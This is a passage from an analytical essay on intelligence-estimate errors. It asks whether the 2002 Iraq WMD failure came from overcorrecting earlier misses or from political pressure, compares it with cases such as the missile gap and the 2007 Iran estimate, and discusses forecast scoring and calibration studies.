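The judgement about chemical weapons also depended on the one about biological weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they thought that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones as well. He said much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on the BW [biological warfare] confidence". Readers of the estimate saw two judgements made with high confidence and could not tell that both depended heavily on Curveball, whom no American had properly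 questioned.

### The dissents

Three agencies disagreed with parts of the estimate in its own text, and on those points they were closer to the truth than the majority. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research was the only one to reject the main nuclear judgement, because it saw evidence of just a limited effort to rebuild the programme. It agreed with the Energy Department that the aluminium tubes were probably for rockets. Air Force intelligence, which had expertise in drones, thought Iraq's were mainly for reconnaissance.

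The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, efforts to bring its nuclear scientists back together, and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The uranium reports turned out to be based on forged documents, one of which mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that day was a Friday.

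The CIA and the DIA held nearly the opposite view. Without the tubes, they would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The phrase "most agencies believe" therefore covered agencies that had reached the same conclusion through incompatible arguments. A reader who trusted the Energy Department about centrifuges and the CIA about the weakness of the other evidence would have agreed with the State Department, but few readers could have worked this out from the text. The estimate also gave Energy's view of the tubes no more weight than the views of agencies with less nuclear expertise.

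Analysts disagreed less about chemical and biological weapons. Two Army analysts later said that they had preferred the older figure of 10 to 100 tons of chemical agent and that somebody had deliberately left their view out of the estimate. The WMD Commission rejected the complaint because the analysts' agency had several chances to record a dissent and didn't use them.

### What the agencies could have known

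The WMD Commission called analysts' initial suspicion of Iraq reasonable, because Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and obstructed inspectors. Other countries' intelligence services and most of the inspectors suspected him too. The commission doubted that even a spy in his inner circle would have settled the matter. But it thought the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know.

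That was an achievable standard, because the agencies had come close to meeting it in 2000. They suspected then that Iraq had kept some old chemical weapons and wanted to rebuild its programmes, but they had no firm evidence of a new nuclear effort and could not confirm that Iraq was making biological weapons. If they had repeated that assessment in October 2002, they would still have been wrong about the old chemical weapons, but they would have told the president and Congress that nobody had good evidence of new ones.

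## Was the Iraq error caused by overcorrection or by politics?

Between December 2000 and October 2002, American intelligence agencies went from suspecting that Iraq had some old chemical weapons to being highly confident that it was making new ones. Poor evidence such as Curveball's reports explains part of the change, but not why analysts accepted that evidence so readily. They may have overcorrected, because Iraq had fooled them about its nuclear programme until 1991 and its biological weapons until 1995. Or they may have responded to pressure from leaders who wanted a war. We would expect each of these causes, acting alone, to have had different effects.

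| | If overcorrection caused the error | If politics caused it |
|---|---|---|
| When assessments hardened | After 1991 and 1995 | In 2002, as leaders moved towards war |
| Which agencies erred | Those that Iraq had fooled before | Those closest to leaders who wanted war |
| Governments that opposed the war | Their analysts would err too | Their analysts would mostly be right |
| Subjects with no earlier miss | Analysts would stay balanced | Analysts would give way here as well |

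### Overcorrection in Britain

The best evidence of overcorrection comes from Britain, where the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) writes the government's joint intelligence assessments. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler review, compared the JIC's assessments since 1990 with the intelligence reports behind them. It found "a tendency for assessments to be coloured by over-reaction to previous errors", and that past underestimates had affected analysts for longer than past overestimates.

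The timing of the JIC's change of view fits overcorrection. In September 1994 the JIC thought Iraq had little need to hide biological weapons, because it could quickly make more. In August 1995 it thought a large secret stock of chemical weapons unlikely, and the defector Hussein Kamil said that none remained. But his defection also led Iraq to admit to an extensive biological programme, and by June 1996 the JIC no longer believed that Iraq had destroyed that programme. By September 1998 it thought Iraq had probably kept some biological agents and even weapons. Officials told Butler's committee that the JIC had changed its view because of the defection, gaps in Iraq's accounts and Iraq's refusal to cooperate. Butler's committee could see no reliable new intelligence behind the change, which came years before Britain considered an invasion.

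Some of the new suspicion was justified, since a country that has hidden one large programme may well be hiding another. But the committee found that analysts began to apply "a different 'burden of proof'" to Iraq's statements about chemical and biological weapons. They considered fewer alternatives and leaned towards worst cases.

They also lost track of which figures were worst cases. Before the Gulf War, the JIC estimated that Iraq had 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes of chemical agent by assuming that its factories could make 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year and had run at full capacity for two years. That was a sensible figure for generals to plan with, but after May 1991 the JIC stopped saying that its figures rested on such assumptions. Iraq later declared that it had made 3,859 tonnes, put 3,315 tonnes into weapons and used about 80 per cent of those against Iran, which would leave roughly 1,200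 tonnes. An analyst who took the 6,000 tonnes as fact would conclude that Iraq was hiding at least 4,800 tonnes, even if its declaration was complete. Butler's committee saw a risk that analysts had reasoned this way but did not show that they had.

The JIC had also made a large error in the other direction. In November 1990 a single report led it to estimate that Iraq had 15,000 to 22,000 tonnes of agent, about four to six times the total Iraq later said it had ever made. If analysts had learned equally from both kinds of error, this one would have made them warier of alarming reports.

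The JIC's nuclear assessments are harder to fit into this explanation. Its analysts had been badly wrong about Iraq's nuclear programme too, and in October 1991 they concluded that Iraq could have had a bomb by 1993, at least two years earlier than they had thought before the war. Even so, in 1995 they judged a report that Iraq had once been three months from a weapon "very unlikely to be true". Butler's committee praised them for stating which earlier assessments had been wrong and why, and for considering alternatives at each stage.

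This suggests that a miss doesn't automatically lead to overcorrection, and that writing down exactly what went wrong may help prevent it. The comparison is imperfect, because chemical and biological programmes can use civilian equipment and are easier to hide than nuclear ones. But American nuclear analysts, who had been surprised in the same way in 1991, did overcorrect.

### The sudden change in 2002

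It is less clear how surprises in 1991 and 1995 could have caused a change in 2002. In *A Job Half Done*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Cirincione and Orton (2004) argue that public American assessments were "fairly reasonable" until 2002. Early that year, the agencies believed that war and inspections had destroyed most of Iraq's weapons capacity. They had no direct evidence that any chemical or biological weapons remained, although they thought some might. By October they were giving tonnages and describing active programmes.

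Cirincione and Orton see five signs of unusual pressure:

- Vice President Cheney repeatedly visited CIA headquarters.
- Officials demanded the raw intelligence behind the analysts' reports.
- The agencies wrote the estimate unusually fast.
- The estimate contained an unusual number of dissents.
- Political appointees at the Defense Department set up their own intelligence operation.

The speed and the dissents are weak evidence of political pressure. The agencies hurried to meet a deadline from Senator Durbin, who later voted against the war, and the dissents show that agencies felt able to disagree in writing. The other three signs show that officials applied pressure, but not that analysts gave in to it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. It also concedes that the agencies had probably been overestimating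 Iraq's chemical and biological weapons before 2002.

New evidence, most of it bad, also explains part of the shift. Curveball's reports had arrived by September 2001, and the extra satellite photographs began in March 2002. The CIA had favoured the centrifuge theory of the aluminium tubes since April 2001, before the 11 September attacks and long before anyone asked for an estimate to support a war.

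The political scientist Joshua Rovner makes a better case that politics caused the error in an essay for FPRI, a foreign policy think tank. He distinguishes direct politicisation, in which officials bully analysts, from indirect politicisation, in which they signal what they want to hear. He thinks the indirect kind began in earnest in the summer of 2002, when officials kept asking the same questions and analysts could see which answers were welcome. Until then, he argues, analysts had been candid about how little they knew. Afterwards, their papers for senior officials sounded much more certain than the CIA's internal documents, as its director, George Tenet, later admitted.

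Rovner also relays a story about Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, whom French intelligence had recruited. Sabri reportedly said that Iraq had no mobile biological factories. When a CIA officer asked for a meeting at headquarters to discuss Sabri's information, someone there refused and told him that this was no longer about intelligence but "about regime change." If the story is accurate, at least one person at the CIA thought that contrary evidence no longer mattered. The story doesn't show how many others thought so, or that the meeting would have changed the estimate.

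In Britain, politics had a clearer effect on what the public read. In September 2002 the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in the JIC's name. According to Rovner, a member of the prime minister's communications staff had suggested this because the JIC's name would interest the media more. Butler's committee found that the dossier stayed within the JIC's judgements but left out warnings about how little intelligence supported some of them. For example, its readers did not learn that Iraq would have to re-engineer the aluminium tubes substantially before using them in centrifuges.

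The committee found no sign that departments' policy aims had distorted the JIC's assessments themselves. It did find that the shortage of sources and the urgent demand for intelligence had led officials to trust untried agents more than usual. A report from a new source became important just before the dossier appeared, but the Secret Intelligence Service kept it from the government's weapons experts. The Service withdrew the report in July 2003. Leaders' urgent need for intelligence had therefore lowered the standard of evidence, even if nobody had asked for a particular answer.

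### The Pentagon's own analysis of al-Qaeda

Officials put at least as much pressure on analysts over a different question, whether Iraq was working with al-Qaeda. In January 2002 Paul Wolfowitz, by then deputy defense secretary, told Douglas Feith, the under secretary for policy, to look into the links. Feith's office had a small Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group and some intelligence analysts on loan. In July one of those analysts, from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), wrote a paper called "Iraq and al Qaeda: Making the Case".

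At a hearing in February 2007, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008), the Pentagon's acting Inspector General, Thomas Gimble, described what happened next. A senior DIA analyst disagreed with more than half of the paper's 26 points. Feith's staff nevertheless gave Tenet a briefing based on the paper on 15 August. Tenet called the briefing useful, but later said he had disagreed with it and only wanted to end the meeting politely. Five days later the two sides met to discuss their differences, and the CIA made minor changes to its report.

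In September Feith's staff took the briefing to the White House without telling Tenet. They described a meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, the leader of the 11 September hijackers, as a "known contact". The intelligence agencies thought nobody could verify the meeting, and Gimble said it later proved not to have happened. The staff also called the relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda "mature" and "symbiotic", which the agencies did not believe. In one slide the staff complained of "fundamental problems" in how the agencies judged the evidence and suggested that the agencies were demanding legal proof. Feith's staff wanted a lower standard of proof for the link with al-Qaeda, much as analysts had already adopted one for the weapons.

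Gimble found that this work was legal and authorised but "inappropriate", because the briefings did not clearly show that the intelligence agencies disagreed. According to The Washington Times (2007), Feith's successor, Eric Edelman, called the work appropriate and pointed out that Wolfowitz and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had ordered it. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (2007) quoted a Senate committee's finding that officials' probing questions had improved the CIA's reports. *Misconception 2*, on Feith's War and Decision website, claims that the dispute began because the CIA was politicising its own reporting.

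None of these replies answers Gimble's objection, although officials are entitled to question analysts and will sometimes be right. Competitive analysis helps decision-makers only if they learn that the two teams disagree, and White House officials were hearing only one side.

*Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by former senior CIA officers, compares how political interest affected analysis of Iraq's links to al-Qaeda and of its weapons. Constant questions about al-Qaeda led analysts to search exhaustively for links, but they still concluded that Iraq and al-Qaeda had no operational relationship. On weapons, the analysts already agreed with the officials, so any pressure could only reinforce their view. Kerr and colleagues think that with less political interest analysts might have been more inclined to examine their assumptions about the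 weapons, but probably would not have changed their minds.

The reviewers were judging their old profession and may have been generous to it. Their comparison is still some of the best evidence, because the analysts faced the same leaders at the same time on both subjects. It shows that pressure was not enough to make them adopt a view they thought was wrong, but it doesn't rule out that pressure affected them where they already suspected the worst and the evidence was ambiguous.

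### Could the inquiries have detected pressure?

The WMD Commission reported that analysts "universally asserted" that political pressure had never made them change a judgement. It blamed the error on scarce intelligence and poor analysis. But the commission had no mandate to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence and, according to a news summary on the security website OODA Loop, made no formal judgement about it.

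Asking analysts whether they changed their judgements is a good way to detect bullying but often misses subtler influence. Paul Pillar, the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East and South Asia before the war, made this objection in a television interview excerpted in Truthdig's *CIA Veteran*. He said that the commission's otherwise good work had missed subtle politicisation. An analyst who knows what the White House wants may check a welcome report less carefully than an unwelcome one without realising it. Senator Jay Rockefeller, whom Cirincione and Orton quote, said that Tenet, Kerr and the CIA's ombudsman had all reported evidence of pressure.

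Pillar's account is plausible but difficult to test, since it predicts that the people affected will deny it. Another of his arguments is easier to check. In an article quoted in *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he says that the agencies did not support the case for war. They thought Saddam was unlikely to use his weapons against the United States, or give them to terrorists, unless the United States invaded. On this view, President Bush's decision to go to war did not depend on the agencies' error about the weapons, because he was prepared to disregard their judgment about whether Saddam would use them.

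In June 2008 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, by then under Democratic control, published a report comparing officials' public statements with the intelligence. Most statements about weapons matched the agencies' estimates, although officials often left out doubts and disagreements. Statements that Iraq had a partnership with al-Qaeda did not match the intelligence. The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* argues that political manipulation had also affected the earlier investigations. That is a reason to be cautious about their reports, but the 2008 report still points to a difference. Officials overstated what the agencies believed about al-Qaeda, whereas the agencies' own estimates of Iraq's weapons were wrong.

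Britain's later Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016. Its chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002* repeats the Butler review's contrast between the nuclear assessments and the others. Chilcot had also sat on Butler's committee, so this is not independent confirmation. His inquiry added that after the invasion the government and its intelligence agencies were reluctant to admit their failings, even as evidence of them mounted. Jervis (2017), the political scientist who thought analysts had "overlearned" the lesson of 1991, reviewed Chilcot's report. He doubted that much new information would emerge and expected people to keep arguing about motives and causes.

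### Other governments and other agencies

If politics explains the error, governments that did not want a war should have judged Iraq more accurately. Canada, which stayed out of the war, fits this prediction. Alan Barnes of Carleton University found that its intelligence assessments from 2002 and 2003 were largely correct. Barnes, quoted by the Canadian news site paNOW, says the most notable difference was the absence of significant pressure to slant them. Canada did not have better information. Its analysts worked from largely the same intelligence as those in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, according to *History of military intelligence* (Moore, 2020), a historian's blog post on the study.

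Australia joined the invasion, and its two assessment agencies disagreed about Iraq's weapons. The Defence Intelligence Organisation was sceptical throughout, according to The Strategist's *Iraq lessons learned*. The Office of National Assessments, part of the prime minister's department, suddenly took a harder line in September 2002. The change looks like an effect of its closeness to a leader who was preparing for war, although an official inquiry in 2004 found no evidence of politicisation.

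Other countries' views fit overcorrection better than politics. Butler's committee noted that many governments shared the broad view that Iraq probably had chemical and biological weapons or could make them. Those with doubts questioned whether the evidence amounted to proof. Even Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors and resisted drawing conclusions in public, later wrote that his "gut feelings" had told him Iraq still had banned items. He had no reason to please the White House, but he knew well that Iraq had deceived inspectors before.

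Within the American government, expertise predicts who was right better than overcorrection or politics does. Air Force intelligence and the Energy Department were each right about the equipment they knew best. Yet Air Force intelligence belonged to the Defense Department, whose leaders pressed hard for war, and the Energy Department had been surprised in 1991 like everyone else.

### How much needs explaining

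Jervis doubts that better procedures would have produced the right answer. The Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of his book on intelligence failures, says he considers the agencies' interpretation of Saddam "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives". He thinks even hard questions from policymakers would not have changed it much. According to the review, the agencies' real failure was presenting their conclusion with such certainty.

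If that is right, less of the error needs to be explained by overcorrection or politics. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence gave a 70 per cent chance that Iraq had some chemical or biological weapons. Saying it "probably" had them would then have been reasonable, though wrong. Overcorrection or politics would be needed to explain only the step from 70 per cent to near certainty, and the specific claims about new production, mobile factories and a revived nuclear programme.

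Part of that step may need no special cause. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Such officials would probably have been too sure about Iraq even if Iraq had never fooled them and nobody had wanted a war. But ordinary overconfidence doesn't explain why the agencies were so much more cautious in 2000 than in 2002.

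Jervis may also be too forgiving. His defence works better for the general belief that Iraq had some weapons than for the tubes and Curveball, where people inside the government had better information or had already raised doubts. Rovner reports that the political scientist Richard Betts regards the whole episode as a low point in the history of American intelligence.

### How the causes combined

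Overcorrection best explains why analysts put the burden of proof on Iraq. By 1998 British analysts, without any reliable new intelligence, were assuming that Iraq was probably lying when it denied having chemical and biological weapons. American analysts did much the same, and the assumption made analysts too ready to accept weak evidence of weapons. The British case meets three of the four conditions for overcorrection in full: there was an earlier miss, officials gave it as a reason for their new suspicion, and the correction went too far. It only partly meets the remaining condition, one-sided pressure, because analysts remembered underestimates longer than overestimates but nobody seems to have punished them for caution.

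Politics best explains the hurry, the claims about al-Qaeda, and the missing caveats in public documents. It probably also made analysts more certain in 2002, but the evidence for this is mostly circumstantial.

Neither overcorrection nor politics seems to have been enough alone to cause the error. In 2000 the American agencies already distrusted Iraq but faced no campaign for war, and they reported suspicions without claiming to know. On whether Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, they faced heavy pressure but had no existing belief that it was, and they held their position. On Iraq's weapons in 2002, they had both the distrust and the pressure, along with much bad evidence, and they were badly wrong. Three cases can't prove a general rule, but they fit the idea that the earlier misses made analysts easier to push toward seeing a threat.

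The leaders who pushed may also have been overcorrecting, but for the failure to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001. Butler's committee found that Britain's decision in early 2002 to take stronger action against Iraq followed no new intelligence about Iraq's weapons, and that the attacks were part of the background. The attacks could reasonably lead a government to act on a less probable threat, but they were almost no evidence of what weapons Iraq had.

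UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found none of the large programmes the agencies had described. According to Cirincione and Orton, the inspectors said they needed only a few more months to give definitive answers. The JIC wrote only an initial assessment of Iraq's new weapons declaration, on 18 December, and Butler's committee was surprised that nobody re-evaluated the intelligence in early 2003. Rovner blames politics, arguing that agencies could not revise their published conclusions without publicly admitting a mistake. Overcorrection also contributed, since analysts who expected Iraq to hide its weapons did not find an empty site reassuring.

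## Does correcting a miss usually produce a false alarm?

Team B and the 2002 Iraq estimate are famous because they overstated a threat. Cases chosen for that reason can show how a correction goes wrong, but not how often. Suppose an agency raises a false alarm in 40 per cent of its major estimates, whatever happened before. A false alarm will then follow about four in ten misses by chance, and a historian who collects only those cases will think that misses cause false alarms.

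The table lists the cases described so far alongside some that ended differently. The sample is still hand-picked, because nobody has compiled a full list.

| Earlier error | Remedy | Next estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on Soviet ICBMs, but the Sputnik satellite was a shock (1957) | Assume a faster and larger programme | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | Four |
| False alarms about who wanted nuclear weapons (1957–58), then a miss on Israel | Collect more evidence, including on political motives | Judgements of 1960–66 | About 87% right |
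| Forecasts of Soviet missile numbers too low (1960s) | Outside critics and gloomier assumptions | Very accurate missiles and fast modernisation (late 1970s) | Less accurate, slower |
| Iraq's nuclear programme underestimated by the United States (1990) | Presume that Iraq is hiding things | Iraq is rebuilding the programme (2002) | It was not |
| The same miss in Britain | Write down what went wrong | Measured nuclear assessments (1990s) | No revived programme |
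| Suspected complacency about missiles (1995) | Ask what states could build | North Korea or Iran could threaten America within five years of deciding to (1998) | North Korea tested an ICBM in 2017; Iran had tested none by 2025 |
| False alarm over Iraq (2002) | Check sources harder | Iran halted weapons work in 2003 (2007) | Largely right |

### The missile gap

According to Garthoff, the estimates that US intelligence agencies wrote between 1954 and March 1957 put the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. But after the Soviet Union first tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October, many Americans concluded that their government had badly underestimated Soviet rocketry.

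The agencies then abandoned a good forecast by moving the date forward to 1958 or 1959. In December 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union might have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and 500 by mid-1961, but it had four in 1961. In August 1960 they still forecast up to 700 by mid-1963, but the Soviet force levelled off that year at 209. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap" that such figures implied.

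Analysts disagreed about why the Soviet Union paused its missile tests for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Those at the CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile had problems. Air Force analysts thought it worked and that testing had stopped because the Soviet Union was already deploying it. Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961. Soviet leaders had built only a handful of their bulky first ICBM and were waiting for a better one.

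The missile gap is a poor example of overcorrection, since the agencies had no earlier miss on ICBMs to correct. They had just overestimated Soviet aircraft. Between 1955 and 1957 they forecast 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers. If agencies simply swung away from their latest error, this "bomber gap" should have made them sceptical about missiles. Garthoff blames the overestimates on thin evidence and a preference for worst cases. Throughout these years the agencies were also underestimating medium-range bombers and missiles. They did swing in the other direction after the missile gap, when they underestimated the ICBM build-up of the later 1960s.

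### What could North Korea build?

In 1995 the intelligence agencies estimated that no country other than the established nuclear powers would have a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous American states within 15 years. Republicans in Congress thought the estimate complacent and set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary who would soon hold the post again. Its nine members included Wolfowitz, who had been on Team B, but also Richard Garwin, a physicist who doubted that missile defences would work.

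The commission reported unanimously in July 1998. It thought the agencies had expected poor countries to develop missiles as the superpowers had, with long test programmes and high standards of accuracy and safety. In its view, a country that wanted only to frighten America could skip much of that and buy help from abroad. So the commission asked what a state could build, and concluded that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States within about five years of deciding to, and Iraq within ten. It added that for several of those years America might not know the decision had been made.

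Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. It failed to put a satellite in orbit, but American analysts hadn't expected the third stage, and the commission seemed to have been right. North Korea's progress was much slower after that. A larger rocket failed within a minute of launch in 2006, and the country didn't put a satellite in orbit until 2012. It first tested an ICBM in July 2017, 19 years after the warning. Iran orbited a satellite in 2009 but had tested no ICBM by 2025. That year the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could have one by 2035 if it chose to build it.

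This record doesn't strictly refute the commission, because its five years began when a country decided to build an ICBM. Outsiders rarely know when a government has made that decision, and Iran may never have made it. But a president also needs to know how likely the decision is. If Iran had a 10 per cent chance of deciding to build an ICBM and then an even chance of finishing one within five years, the chance that it would do both was 5 per cent. The commission's warning covered only the second step, but many readers took it as a forecast for 2003.

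The supposedly complacent estimate of 1995 was correct, since no new country had such a missile by 2010. The Rumsfeld Commission was therefore correcting an error the agencies had not made. Its method still influenced them, and they began to report what countries could do alongside what they would probably do. In 1999 they wrote that within 15 years America would most likely face ICBMs from North Korea and probably from Iran, but neither country had tested one by 2014.

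By 2017 the agencies seem to have been too relaxed about North Korea. Good Authority, a political science site, discusses a *New York Times* report that officials told President Trump he had at least four years to stop North Korea from building a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. North Korea first tested an ICBM less than six months into his term. Earlier false alarms may have made analysts cautious, but there is no public evidence that they did, and North Korea had also sped up its testing.

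### Iran after Iraq

The 2007 estimate on Iran is the clearest candidate for a swing in the other direction. In 2005 the agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Two years later they judged, also with high confidence, that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". The Washington Times (2015) relays the charge that the agencies, still shaken by their failure over Iraq, had politicised the estimate.

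The timing of the estimate fits the idea that analysts had become more reluctant to raise an alarm, but its content fits less well. *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2008) explains that the agencies greatly changed their view of Iran's intentions but hardly changed their view of its capabilities. They still thought that Iran would probably be able to make enough uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015, and that it was at least keeping the option open. Reluctance alone would probably have led analysts to soften both judgements. Officials said that new intelligence had arrived in the summer of 2007 and that analysts had tested whether Iran had planted it; Curveball's claims had not been checked as carefully.

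International inspectors largely confirmed the judgement in 2015. They found that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, and that some work continued until 2009 without getting beyond feasibility studies. "Halted" was therefore slightly too strong, and the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council were closer to the truth in having only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole programme.

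The estimate's presentation was worse than its analysis. A footnote defined "program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, which excluded the enrichment plant that Iran had declared. Making the uranium is usually the hardest part of building a bomb, so readers who saw only the first sentence could easily have underestimated the danger. President Bush later complained that the estimate had tied his hands. The Iraq error had made the agencies more careful about evidence, and perhaps too eager to announce good news, but they didn't follow that false alarm with a miss on Iran.

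### Learning who wanted the bomb

The best example of a correction that worked comes from the years of the missile gap. Miller (2021) collected almost 200 American judgements from 1957 to 1966 about which countries wanted nuclear weapons. About 80 per cent of those clear enough to test were correct, but the early ones were very inaccurate.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that a country would seek or get nuclear weapons | 44% correct (of 32) | 84% correct (of 51) |
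| Predictions that it would not | 64% correct (of 11) | 88% correct (of 105) |

In the 1950s the agencies repeatedly and wrongly suspected Canada, Sweden, Japan, West Germany and others. The online appendix to Miller's article *Learning to Predict Proliferation* shows that false alarms then fell sharply while misses hardly changed. Simply raising the threshold for suspicion would have reduced false alarms but increased misses, so the agencies had become better at telling real threats from false ones. The improvement was largest for the countries they had made intelligence targets in 1958, which suggests that analysts learned by looking harder at them.

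Miller tests several other explanations for the rise in accuracy. The new Corona satellites mostly photographed the nuclear programmes of other countries, and they could not show intentions. Accuracy had already jumped by 1960, before President Kennedy made the subject a priority. Analysts also wrote slightly fewer untestable judgements than before, so vaguer language doesn't explain the rise. However, the early sample is only 43 judgements from two years, and Miller can't rule out that better junior analysts had arrived.

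The agencies then suffered a serious miss when they failed to detect Israel's nuclear programme in good time. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* suggests that early American pressure on France and Norway, which were supplying Israel, might have ended the programme at the start. In January 1961 an interagency committee reviewed the failure and asked for more collection, more sharing of information and fuller reporting on why countries might want a bomb. About 85 per cent of the testable judgements from 1961 to 1966 were right, even though the miss could have led analysts to overcorrect. A similar estimate from 1974 was just as accurate. The committee had told analysts to find out more, which is safer than telling them to be more suspicious.

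### Accountability ping-pong

The best-known theory of such swings is the accountability ping-pong described earlier, in which critics push an agency back and forth between misses and false alarms. In *Judging political judgment* (2014), Tetlock and Mellers sum up the lesson agencies learn as "don't make the last mistake".

They also expect agencies to protect themselves by being vague. An analyst may write that a new North Korean leader could bring sharp changes in a hostile or friendly direction, and nobody can show that this was wrong. "Quite possible" might mean one chance in ten or seven in ten. When forecasts are this vague, critics can't calculate an error rate and have only the few disasters everyone remembers as evidence.

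The theory that correcting a miss tends to produce a false alarm is plausible, but Tetlock and Mellers did not count how often such swings happen. They cite the attacks of 2001 and the Iraq estimate, and otherwise rely on research into how people and organisations respond to blame. Neither the bomber gap followed by the missile gap nor Miller's record fits the theory.

Their remedy is to have analysts attach numbers to forecasts and then score them. The usual measure is the Brier score,

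(f − o)²,

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose an analyst honestly thinks an attack has a 20 per cent chance, and is right about that. Saying 20 per cent earns an average score of

0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16.

The average score worsens to 0.25 if the analyst says 50 per cent to be safe, and is 0.20 if the analyst says zero to avoid causing alarm. Over many forecasts, the score penalises both threat inflation and false reassurance.

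Politicians may reply that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, and Tetlock and Mellers use Cheney's one percent doctrine as an example. They think a leader who can't tolerate even a 1 per cent chance of a miss should argue for that position in public rather than press analysts for higher numbers. They also suggest scores that weight the two errors differently, but simple weighting can reward analysts for overstating the risk. If misses counted ten times as much, an analyst who believed the chance of an attack was 20 per cent would get the best average score by saying 71 per cent.

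Some evidence suggests that scoring helps. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Earlier research had warned that judging people by results makes their judgement worse, but this study found long-term benefits. However, its forecasters did not have to answer to a congressional committee. Tetlock and Mellers jokingly acknowledge that an analyst whose only error was missing World War III shouldn't expect public acclaim.

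### What happened when Canada kept score

A division of Canadian intelligence analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had already started scoring its forecasts. Alan Barnes, who ran the division and later wrote the study of Canada's Iraq assessments discussed above, had the analysts record a number behind each verbal forecast, so that "very unlikely" meant 10 per cent. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts had made between 2005 and 2011. Two experts from outside the division judged what had happened.

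The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. In 94 per cent of cases, they gave a probability above 50 per cent to an event that happened or below 50 per cent to one that didn't. For a pair of events of which only one happened, there was also a 94 per cent chance that they had rated that one more likely. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. The forecasts were also well calibrated, with stated probabilities typically differing from actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points.

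Most of that gap came from underconfidence. Events the analysts called 75 per cent likely happened more often than that, and events they called 25 per cent likely happened less often. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on questions that mattered most to policymakers. In Policy Options, Mandel attributes this to pressure on analysts to get important calls right.

Underconfidence about unlikely events can have the same effect as threat inflation. Mandel and Barnes found that they could improve the analysts' calibration by changing every 25 per cent to 10 per cent, and every 10 per cent to zero. If some of those events were attacks or coups, cautious analysts had overstated the danger, and a government that acted on anything above 5 per cent would have acted too often. The study doesn't separate threats from other events, so we can't tell whether this happened. On average, though,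 the analysts' probabilities were within one percentage point of how often the events occurred, so they had no general tendency to overestimate how likely events were.

Tetlock and Mellers welcomed the study but doubted that the questions were hard. Ninety-six per cent of the forecasts covered less than a year, and for more than half of them the analysts were almost certain and right. Predicting that two countries won't go to war within six months is usually easy. The estimates of Soviet missiles were made years ahead. *Long range subjective probability*, a study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5 to 25 years, found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders.

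Mandel and Barnes also left out forecasts that were too vague to score. When they included these with middling values, accuracy fell only slightly. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found good accuracy but underconfidence. Researchers at the American research organisation MITRE scored ten published intelligence products, including the main judgements of two National Intelligence Estimates, and found them reasonably calibrated.

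Friedman's survey of security officials, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found overconfidence instead. Statements that the officials called 90 per cent likely were true less than 60 per cent of the time. But the officials answered quick questions alone, while the Canadian analysts worked on their own subjects, and managers and colleagues challenged their drafts. The two results are compatible if review removes much of the overconfidence in first impressions, although the questions also differed in difficulty.

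An agency has to measure which way its judgments err before it can correct them. Friedman found that two minutes of reading about overconfidence improved officials' scores, almost entirely by making them more cautious. The same warning would probably have made the Canadian analysts worse. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, worry that such blanket warnings mostly shift thresholds and leave decision-makers with vaguer advice.

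### How general is the tendency?

The table lists four real misses: Soviet missile numbers, Israel's nuclear programme, and Iraq's nuclear programme as seen from Washington and from London. Overstated threats followed two of them. Four hand-picked cases can't establish how often a miss leads to a false alarm, but they show that it doesn't always.
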